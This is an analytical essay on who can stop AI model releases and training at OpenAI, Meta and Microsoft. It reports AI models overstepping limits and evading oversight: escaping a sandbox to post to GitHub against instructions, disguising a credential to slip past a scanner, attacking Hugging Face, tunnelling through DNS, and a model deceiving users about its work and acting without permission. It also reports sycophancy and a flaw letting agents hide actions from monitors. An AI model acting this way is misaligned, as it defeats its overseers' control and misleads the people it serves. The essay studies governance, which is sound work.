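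The assessors have some independence. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports but cannot object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of firms but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors' published findings could give directors a second source of information about the models, but their work so far does not include checking how OpenAI makes its release decisions.

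### What the committee has to know

Under the Preparedness Framework, a model needs the chief executive's approval but not the committee's. The framework says that the committee "will be given visibility into processes, and can review decisions". The committee's veto is stronger than the stop authority described earlier in that the chief executive cannot overrule it, but weaker in that a release goes ahead unless the directors act beforehand.

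To use the veto in time, the directors would need to know about the planned release, the test results and the reviewer's objection. Much of this information comes from the executives whose decision they are checking. The committee can demand reports, but it has to know what to ask for. A summary such as "The group discussed the filters and identified further improvements" could be accurate but omit that most members opposed the launch.

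Sometimes the executives do not know about a problem either. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A committee that relied on management's reports could not have intervened. The power to halt a release would also have been of limited use, because the agents were running on experimental models inside OpenAI's research environment.

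California also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. No court has yet tested these allegations. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards OpenAI had produced since July.

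The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack among warning signs that the Foundation may not be supervising the company as independently as the 2025 agreements intended. Another group, the Economic Security Project, asked Bonta to examine whether the Foundation's governance protects it from conflicts of interest. The attack does not prove that directors neglected their duties, and outsiders know too little about what the committee saw to tell whether they did.

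OpenAI has since added checks at earlier stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it becomes available outside the company. This closes part of the gap before release, but the post does not say who can stop a model from advancing. It says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. By contrast, the group reviews every release covered by the 2025 framework. The looser wording may reflect the larger number of decisions the post describes, many of them about training, but it leaves the group's role in the earliest decisions unclear.

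### The case for one decision-maker

A good argument for OpenAI's arrangement is that if the chief executive alone decides, the directors know whom to hold responsible for a harmful release. If he needed the advisory group's consent, he could blame the group for approving the model, and its members could say they had relied on him. Schuett advised companies against dividing responsibility for this reason, and Campos and colleagues likewise separated the people who advise on risk from those who decide.

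The chief executive can also weigh the harm of delay, which a safety group might neglect. A model that finds flaws in software can help criminals attack hospital networks, but it can also help hospitals repair them. The rule against filibusters is also useful in emergencies, because a company that has to restrict a model immediately should not have to wait until enough members of the group can meet.

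OpenAI also promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, so there should be a record if the group is overruled. Employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation, within limits for sensitive information. For major releases, OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for going ahead. It does not promise to reveal that the group objected, so customers and regulators may never hear of an override that many employees know about. Still, a chief executive who expects his staff to read the group's objection has some reason to take it seriously.

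A chief executive can be cautious without being forced to, and OpenAI paused training and held back a model in 2026. But he is also responsible for the company's growth and appoints his own advisers, so the design depends heavily on the board. Dismissing him is a drastic remedy, and the directors have reason to doubt that it would work. The board removed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

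The committee's power to hold back a single release is much easier to use, provided the directors hear about the dispute in time. OpenAI could make it more likely that they do without giving the advisory group a veto. Whenever the chief executive wanted to overrule the group, the company could send the group's objection directly to the committee and delay the launch until the directors answered. He would still make every other release decision alone.

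## OpenAI in 2026: paused training and a shelved model

OpenAI stopped or delayed work on its models several times in 2026. Most of these stops concerned training, testing or internal use, and only one ended with the company dropping a planned release. OpenAI usually explained what had gone wrong and what it changed before resuming, but it said much less about who made the decisions. In the table, "alignment" means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

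| Date | What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | Condition for restarting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed 20 July | Staff access to a model built for long tasks | The model got round security restrictions | New tests, further training, monitoring of whole sessions | Limited access resumed before the disclosure |
| July and August | Risky uses of frontier models in research; two weeks of reinforcement learning | The attack on Hugging Face | Stronger isolation and monitoring | Work resumed in stages |
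| 7 August | Astra work that fell short of stricter security rules | Signs of Critical hacking ability | Moving each job to a compliant environment | Restricted release from 3 September |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | The attack and Astra's abilities | More evidence of alignment, stricter security | Restarted 28 August |
| 20 September | Training and testing of the most capable models | An agent evaded network limits | Confidence in additional safeguards | Restarted 1 October |
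| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | None announced | Release dropped |

### The paused internal model

The first stop concerned a model that OpenAI had designed to work alone for very long periods and that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Only OpenAI's staff could use it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes what went wrong during this limited internal use.

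In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. Earlier models had given up at this barrier, but after an hour this one found a weakness in the sandbox and published its entry.

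In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from the server that scored them. A scanner detected an access credential and blocked the attempt. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when its program ran, so the scanner did not detect it.

OpenAI paused access to the model. Its staff built new tests from these failures and trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions. They also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When they replayed a small set of earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. One missed command would have killed every process the model was allowed to stop if it had not timed out. The restart therefore depended partly on a judgement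 of severity, and OpenAI did not say who made it.

Staff closed the GitHub submission quickly, but other contestants had already copied the method. The harm was trivial, but it would not have been if the model had published something dangerous. A review before the model's public release would have come too late to prevent that.

### The Hugging Face attack and the August pauses

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking skills. OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. Nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face.

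OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's response. OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Engineers then decided job by job what could safely resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its monitoring had previously focused on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and had not covered every test that gave a model tools.

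Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) adds that the company moved resources towards safety.

The second reason for slowing down was Astra, a model that had no part in the attack. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. It began to monitor every use of Astra with tools and required the strictest isolation for all work on the model. On 18 August a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to environments that met the new standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

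The condition for these jobs was fairly clear, since an engineer can check whether an environment blocks internet access. The condition for the largest planned run was vaguer. OpenAI said it would hold the run while smaller experiments produced more evidence of alignment, but it did not say how much evidence would be enough. It restarted the run ten days later, on 28 August, and said only that the new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

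### How OpenAI released a model it rated Critical

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. That rating called for a halt in development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, yet AFP reported that the rollout of GPT-6 Astra began on 3 September.

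On paper, OpenAI's framework does not forbid the release of a Critical model. OpenAI argued that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it built protections, and that these now "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", the standard in its framework. It also limited the use of Astra for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, with a wider programme for defenders to follow.

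OpenAI supported the argument with test results. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were typical and independent, a user who tried five would still have about a 36% chance of getting at least one past Astra. OpenAI therefore also relied on other safeguards, including software that screens requests and tighter limits for accounts it considers risky.

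Another test copied the conditions of the Hugging Face attack and gave the model a chance to break into surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of runs, while Astra never tried. The result is encouraging, but the test covers a failure that OpenAI already knew about. The company called Astra its most aligned model to date.

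It is less clear whether OpenAI followed the rule on halting development. If the rule applied from the formal rating on 1 September, the halt ended as soon as it began, because OpenAI announced the rating and said that its safeguards were adequate at the same time. If it applied from 7 August, when OpenAI first suspected that the model was Critical, some Astra training and testing continued during the halt. OpenAI could reply that the framework requires it only to *specify* the safeguards before continuing development, and that it had done this by setting security standards for Astra work.

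That reading is defensible, and OpenAI deserves some credit for acting on preliminary evidence more than three weeks before the formal rating. But OpenAI chose the date of the rating, wrote the standard for the safeguards and judged whether it had met that standard. In its post of 1 September, it mentions neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board's committee, so readers cannot tell from the post whether anyone outside the development teams reviewed these judgements.

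### The September pause

On 20 September a research model in training bypassed the limits on its internet access. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's account, the model exploited a faulty setting in the company's handling of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. It used DNS queries to reach an outside chatbot, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a Russian report. OpenAI said one of its monitors caught the incident. This was an improvement on July, when the company learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

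OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. In *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report, Beaumont linked the pause to the company's disclosure that agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. OpenAI later linked the pause to the DNS incident. It lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it began on the day of that incident, before the disclosure.

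OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". To test its defences, it set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents found unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. The company repaired the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems and then resumed training.

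The search for weaknesses gives the restart a better basis than a general assurance would. But the condition still depended on OpenAI's own confidence, so the company could decide for itself when it had been met. The models had been training for three weeks when the public learned of the restart on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gave that date and also reported that OpenAI had barred internet access during training.

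### Why OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported on 28 September that the company had abandoned the plan after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. OpenAI made the decision public one day before its annual developer conference, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

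Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users honestly what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

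Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", which means giving up when the model meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a hospital's appointment system, but the agent lacks access to one of the databases. A lazy agent stops there even if a simple, permitted alternative exists, while an overly persistent one finds a colleague's password and uses it. Training that rewards only finished tasks encourages both the permitted alternative and the stolen password, because either one gets the agent past the obstacle.

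The trade-off also makes it easy for product and safety teams to disagree about the same results. Say an older model finishes 80 of 100 tasks, all with permission, and a newer one finishes 95, five of them without permission. A product manager who counts finished tasks will see a clear improvement, while a safety reviewer will want to know what happened in those five. If the model also gives false accounts of its work, as GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes did, the reviewer may have trouble finding those tasks.

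In news reports, Beaumont called the decision a delay, whereas Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would concentrate on making future models safer. Zeff's description fits better. A delay implies that the model can be released once it meets some condition, but OpenAI announced none, and it apparently meant to move on to later models that it expected to be even more capable.

Three days after the announcement, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. Neither CBS News nor Beaumont reported whether staff could keep using GPT-6.1 Astra. If they could, dropping the release removed only part of the risk.

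The case also shows why approval of one model should not carry over to the next. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra for staying within its authorised scope far more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.1 Astra had a similar name and was more capable, but it stayed within its scope less reliably than GPT-6 Astra.

### Who decided

OpenAI's posts on the July and August pauses and on the release of GPT-6 Astra use "we" for every decision, so they do not identify who approved the pauses. It may have been Sam Altman, since the chief executive has the final say on releases.

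Altman defended the August slowdown in public. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quoted him as writing that the company had always said it would act if it felt models' capabilities "were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". This shows that he supported the decision, but not whether he made it on his own initiative, accepted a recommendation or gave way to the directors.

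The record on GPT-6.1 Astra is a little fuller because it includes the researchers who raised concerns and Jain, the safety executive who explained the outcome. But her explanation could have been the same whether she refused to approve the model, Altman followed the advisory group's recommendation, or the board's committee made clear that it would block the release. Only the first would suggest that the head of safety systems has the authority to stop a release.

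No public evidence shows that Altman wanted to go ahead in any of these cases and was overruled. The stops therefore show that OpenAI can be cautious when its leaders agree, but they are little evidence of what happens when a safety executive and the chief executive disagree. Outsiders are also more likely to hear about a cancelled launch than about an objection that failed. Business Standard, relaying a report by Axios, wrote that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether some unreleased models could ever be released safely. Some questioned whether to keep training more capable models before safety methods improve. The report does not say what came of these doubts.

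### Stopping a model before release

A veto over public releases would not have enabled a safety reviewer to prevent any of the three incidents. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, the model published the contest entry during internal use, and the contact with an outside chatbot happened during training. According to ITPro, California's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

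Internal use can also increase the damage a model can do. OpenAI's employees may give a model wider access to the internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure, according to IT之家. A customer's model would normally have no access to OpenAI's internal systems. The authority to stop a model therefore has to begin before release, and include the power to delay a training run or internal deployment until safeguards are ready and to interrupt one that has gone wrong.

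On 28 September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), by November every research job in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable. This requires the kind of approval used for releases at the start of research. Raj does not report who approves the safety cases. If the lead researcher's own manager does, the first line is approving its own work.

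The August post describes a rule for interruptions that comes close to stop authority. When a monitor identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. No one has to persuade an executive first. However, the post does not explain what happens if the researchers are sure that the alarm is false and the safety team is not.

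OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, so up to an hour could pass before a pause. The model in the GitHub incident escaped its sandbox in only an hour. In November the company introduced Control Room, a central service that must authorise each research job's requests for output from a model. A monitor can have Control Room end a job, which stops the output within 35 seconds. If the service fails, it rejects all requests.

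Control Room can stop only what a monitor or a person notices. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found earlier in the year in a pilot review of OpenAI's systems. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, The Straits Times reported. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

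There are good objections to giving a second-line team power over training. Developers run far more experiments than they release models, and a small team approving every experiment would either hold up the research or stop reading the documents. Broad pauses also interrupt safety work, which is why OpenAI moved its safety and alignment jobs to the new environments first. Limited internal use can also reveal failures that tests miss, as it did in the GitHub incident, and a safety reviewer who refused every internal deployment until the tests were perfect would lose this information.

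These objections mostly concern approving every experiment. A company could instead let the second line set conditions for ordinary work, approve the largest runs individually and interrupt anything that breaches a security boundary. This would still be a substantial burden. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output, and it said the new security standards had delayed its research.

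Competition makes these costs harder to accept. On 30 November OpenAI published a statement by Altman, its president Greg Brockman and the company, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It said that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that the company was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). (Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next model's early training on the same day, as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.)

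OpenAI proposed requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass successive capability thresholds. It suggested setting these thresholds partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a language model predicts text (lower is better). A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were picking among ten equally likely words. Engineers can measure perplexity on a saved copy of a model during training, so a company could schedule a safety review long before release. But perplexity does not measure honesty or respect for permissions, the two points on which GPT-6.1 Astra failed. Such a threshold could determine when a review must happen, but the company would still need someone with the authority to act on the review's findings.

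## When product teams judge their own safety: OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that some of its testers had doubts about, and withdrew it within days. That spring Meta began letting product teams launch most changes to its apps without approval from a human reviewer. In 2022 Microsoft tried an early version of GPT-4 on users in India before the safety board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed the model. In each case, a launch could go ahead without the consent of the people whose job was to look for problems.

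### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger people's mental health or make them rely too much on the chatbot.

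OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to the last stage of training, in which the model writes answers, several "reward signals" rate them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Staff set the weight of each signal. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

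The update went through several checks before launch.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No test for sycophancy |
| Expert testing | How the model behaves when experienced staff spend time with it | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
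| User trial | Ratings and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

At OpenAI, a poor result on the safety tests could block a launch. The company also measured how often its models stated falsehoods or deceived people, but used these results mostly to track progress. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, but the launch review did not yet include any of this work. The expert testers did not identify sycophancy as the problem either, though some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

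OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later said this was the wrong call. It did not say who made the decision. OpenAI's formal approval chain deals with severe harms such as biological weapons and was not designed for this kind of fault.

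The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model with each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours and could not undo the advice users had already received.

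The software developer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the user trial over the expert testing, which OpenAI nicknamed "vibe checks" (Willison, 2025). OpenAI judges such user trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the training. A model that has learned to win approval will probably win it in a trial too, so the good result was weak evidence that the model had not become too eager to please.

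A separate safety department would not necessarily have caught the problem. The testers who noticed something were experienced model designers, and an outsider with a checklist might have seen only good scores. The testers knew enough to question the launch, but their doubts did not delay it.

The testers' warning also looks clearer in hindsight than it was. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and it did not say how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out well. If testers had doubts about most updates, a rule that any doubt blocks a launch would have stopped harmless ones too. A vague objection could instead delay the launch until someone runs a more specific test. For example, a tester could ask the model the same set of questions as two users with opposite opinions, and count how often the answers change to suit the user.

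After the rollback, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. It said it would block a release over deception, unreliability, false statements or personality problems, even if the only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' impressions and the user trial looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the launch review and planned an early trial for users who wanted to give feedback.

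This changed what counts as a reason to stop a release. When OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, one of its two reasons was that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. Before May 2025, deception would have counted mainly as a measure of progress. But OpenAI did not say who would approve a model's behaviour, or whether that person would be independent of the team that wanted to launch it.

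### Meta's product reviews

While OpenAI was giving testers' doubts more weight, Meta was reducing the number of launches that needed a reviewer's approval. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, described the change using internal documents. For years, risk assessors had to approve updates to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before they could reach billions of users. The assessors considered whether an update might violate privacy, harm children or spread misleading content. The approval requirement gave them something close to the authority to stop a release.

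Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements the team must meet. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements and launches. People no longer review projects by default, but they still review some, for instance when the risks are new or the team wants more feedback.

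Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritize privacy. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that it still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He said the system applied rules that staff had written in advance for the decisions where this was possible. If it found a problem that the rules did not cover, a person would take over.

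Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision that NPR had described, so the disagreement is mostly about what to call them. He has a point, because a rule that a person wrote remains a human decision when software applies it. Software may apply a rule on deleting old data more consistently than a tired reviewer would. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI in its reviews, with people checking the systems.

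The weak point is the questionnaire, because a correct rule gives the wrong result if the answers are wrong or incomplete. Suppose an engineer truthfully writes that a new messaging feature is not aimed at children, but does not know that many 13-year-olds already use the part of the app where it will appear. A human assessor who had worked on other launches might have asked about this, but the questionnaire includes the question only if somebody thought of it in advance.

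Meta's statement that it automates only low-risk decisions could be true even if those decisions make up 90% of the total. But "low-risk" must apply to individual decisions rather than whole subjects. Allyn and Bond found that Meta was considering automated reviews for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Sherman told IAPP that the process would start with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security. Someone therefore has to sort the harmless cases from the dangerous ones within each subject, using information the product team supplies.

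In terms of the three lines model, Meta moved a decision from the second line to first-line teams. Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for products, described this as "empowering product teams". The audits provide some protection because they can reveal a bad rule and prevent the next mistake, but they come too late for a product that has already launched.

Regulators limited the change in some places. A 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has required Meta to review its products for privacy. Meta said in a statement in TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* that it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme. The internal documents also suggested that decisions about products and user data in the European Union would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

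In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* put the number at more than 100, though the Business Insider report relayed by Shibu (2025) in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* did not give one. GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* lists managers of product risk programmes and shared services among those affected. Protti told staff that the company needed fewer people because it had replaced individual manual reviews with a more consistent, automated process. People Matters quoted him as calling the cuts a "natural next step" and repeating that human judgement would remain critical for novel and complex issues.

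Having fewer reviewers does not necessarily weaken reviews of difficult cases. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 reviewers handle 1,000 projects a year, or ten each. If software takes over 900 projects and half the reviewers leave, the other 50 have two each and can study them more closely. The cuts would therefore be less worrying if dangerous projects reliably reached a person. But the extra time does not help when the software wrongly approves a dangerous project, because the remaining reviewers never see it.

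Meta signed the White House Accord in September 2026, but the accord covers how AI models behave and does not require Meta to restore human approval for changes to its apps.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Meta changed its rules on who had to approve a launch, whereas Microsoft did not follow a rule that already existed. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks before public release. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

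Roose (2024) reported the claim in the New York Times. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, initially denied that the test had used any OpenAI model, but reversed this after publication. He then said that Bing had run "a small flight" (a trial of a new feature on some users) that included results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. He added that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later. The NZ Herald's copy of the article contains only the denial, so readers of that version will get the wrong impression.

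Microsoft has therefore confirmed the central fact. Kokotajlo had also heard that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and that the board then did nothing to prevent a wider release. Shaw's second statement does not address these claims. Roose does not report how many people took part in the test or how long it lasted.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, gave a similar account in May 2026 when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said Microsoft had used the model in India before the board had evaluated it. She did not think the model was very dangerous, but she wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents so that people would know it reliably followed its safety procedures when its models became more powerful.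 KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal. The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict does not cast doubt on Microsoft's admission.

OpenAI's directors may have known less than the joint safety board did. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on insiders' accounts. In Hagey's version, Sam Altman did not tell the directors about the test in India. He also told them in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Another former director, McCauley, who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont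 Exedra reported.

For the people in India who used Bing, the model was already live, but a product team could easily regard a small trial like this as part of testing and so run it before the review. OpenAI's own procedure in 2025 put the safety checks before the trial with a small number of users, which is the safer order. A company can remove the ambiguity by requiring approval before any outside user gets access, even in a small trial.

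Approving a model after a test has started is also a weaker check than approving it beforehand. If the board had refused the model at that point, Microsoft would have had to withdraw it and perhaps explain why, which is much harder than refusing a model that nobody has used yet. A technical lock would help, such as requiring product trials to get authorisation from a service like OpenAI's Control Room. A team could then not skip the review by accident, and skipping it on purpose would take some effort.

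### Why safety is hard to separate from development

The people who develop a model also make many of the decisions that determine how safe it is. In a bank, a risk officer can raise the deposit a client must post without redesigning the client's trades. A safety reviewer who finds that a chatbot flatters people can refuse the model, but the developers have to fix it, because the flattery comes from the same training that makes the chatbot helpful. OpenAI trains one model with reward signals for safety, accuracy and popularity, and changing one signal can weaken another.

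The April update also shows why a review is hard to divide into parts. Developers had tested each adjustment separately and found it useful, but the fault appeared when they combined them. A separate safety team that approved only the adjustments developers labelled as relevant to safety might never have examined the change to user ratings.

Expertise is another obstacle to independent review. OpenAI's expert testers could sense that something was wrong because they had spent years designing models and knew how earlier versions behaved. A company that moved all such testers into an independent department would gain better reviewers, but its training teams would lose people who can prevent faults. After two years away from training, the reviewers might also no longer know which new methods cause which problems.

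A separate team also sees only what others show it. The Deployment Safety Board could not review a test that nobody had told it about. Reviewers can demand access to models and raw test results, but only for models they know exist. Even with full access, they may not have enough time, because developers produce far more results than a small team can read.

These difficulties affect some tasks more than others. A separate team can do some tasks well with little involvement in training, such as running a fixed set of tests on a finished model or checking whether a launch had the required approval. Choosing the reward signals is at the other extreme, since it has to happen inside the training team.

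### The case for embedded safety staff

An embedded safety specialist works in the team that builds or sells the model, goes to its meetings and uses its tools. The best argument for this arrangement is that she can influence decisions early. The trouble with GPT-4o began when OpenAI changed the reward signals used to train it. A specialist in the training team could have asked then what the user ratings would teach the model, and suggested giving them less weight. A reviewer who first saw the finished update could only have recommended repairing or rejecting it.

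An embedded specialist also learns things that never appear in a report, such as which tests the engineers distrust and which shortcuts they took to meet a deadline. Engineers may tell a colleague about a problem that they would not volunteer to an inspector. And a team with its own specialist is less likely to assume that safety is another department's job.

But the longer she works with the team, the harder it is for her to oppose them. If she helped choose the reward signals in March, objecting in April would mean admitting she had made a mistake. She also knows how much a delay would hurt her colleagues, and it may hurt her too if the head of product decides her pay. Prime Services Risk, the risk team inside Credit Suisse's business, knew Archegos well but seldom used that knowledge against the client's wishes.

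A weakness of separate teams is that a company can close them. Campbell testified that OpenAI dissolved her team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence, at the end of 2024, and that it also disbanded the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI under human control. Members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but she found none that would let her continue her work. Specialists spread across many product teams take longer to remove, but their influence can fade without any announcement.

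### A reporting line outside the product team

A common compromise is to embed the specialist in the product team but have her report to someone outside it. Suppose the safety reviewer from the earlier example works with the people who train the model, but the second-line safety lead hires her, sets her pay and decides on her next post. The head of product can comment on her work but cannot dismiss her or move her to another project.

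In March she advises the team on its reward signals. In April she notices that the model agrees with users too readily, though the scores are good. She tells the safety lead, without needing the head of product's permission. If the lead has stop authority, he can hold the launch for three days to have the model tested for sycophancy. If he can only advise, reporting outside the product team protects her career but does not delay the launch.

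The EU code leaves room for this arrangement because its separation rule applies to the executive who monitors risk, not to everyone on that executive's staff.

The reporting line cannot solve everything, because the safety lead hears about the training mostly from the embedded specialist. If she comes to share the team's assumptions, he will probably adopt them too. Moving specialists to a different team every year or two would help, but they would lose some of the knowledge that made embedding worthwhile. The specialist also should not approve a model she helped to train. Someone who took no part in the training has to do that, preferably using tests that the training team did not design. The company therefore needs at least two qualified people for each important model, and a small developer may have to hire one of them from outside.

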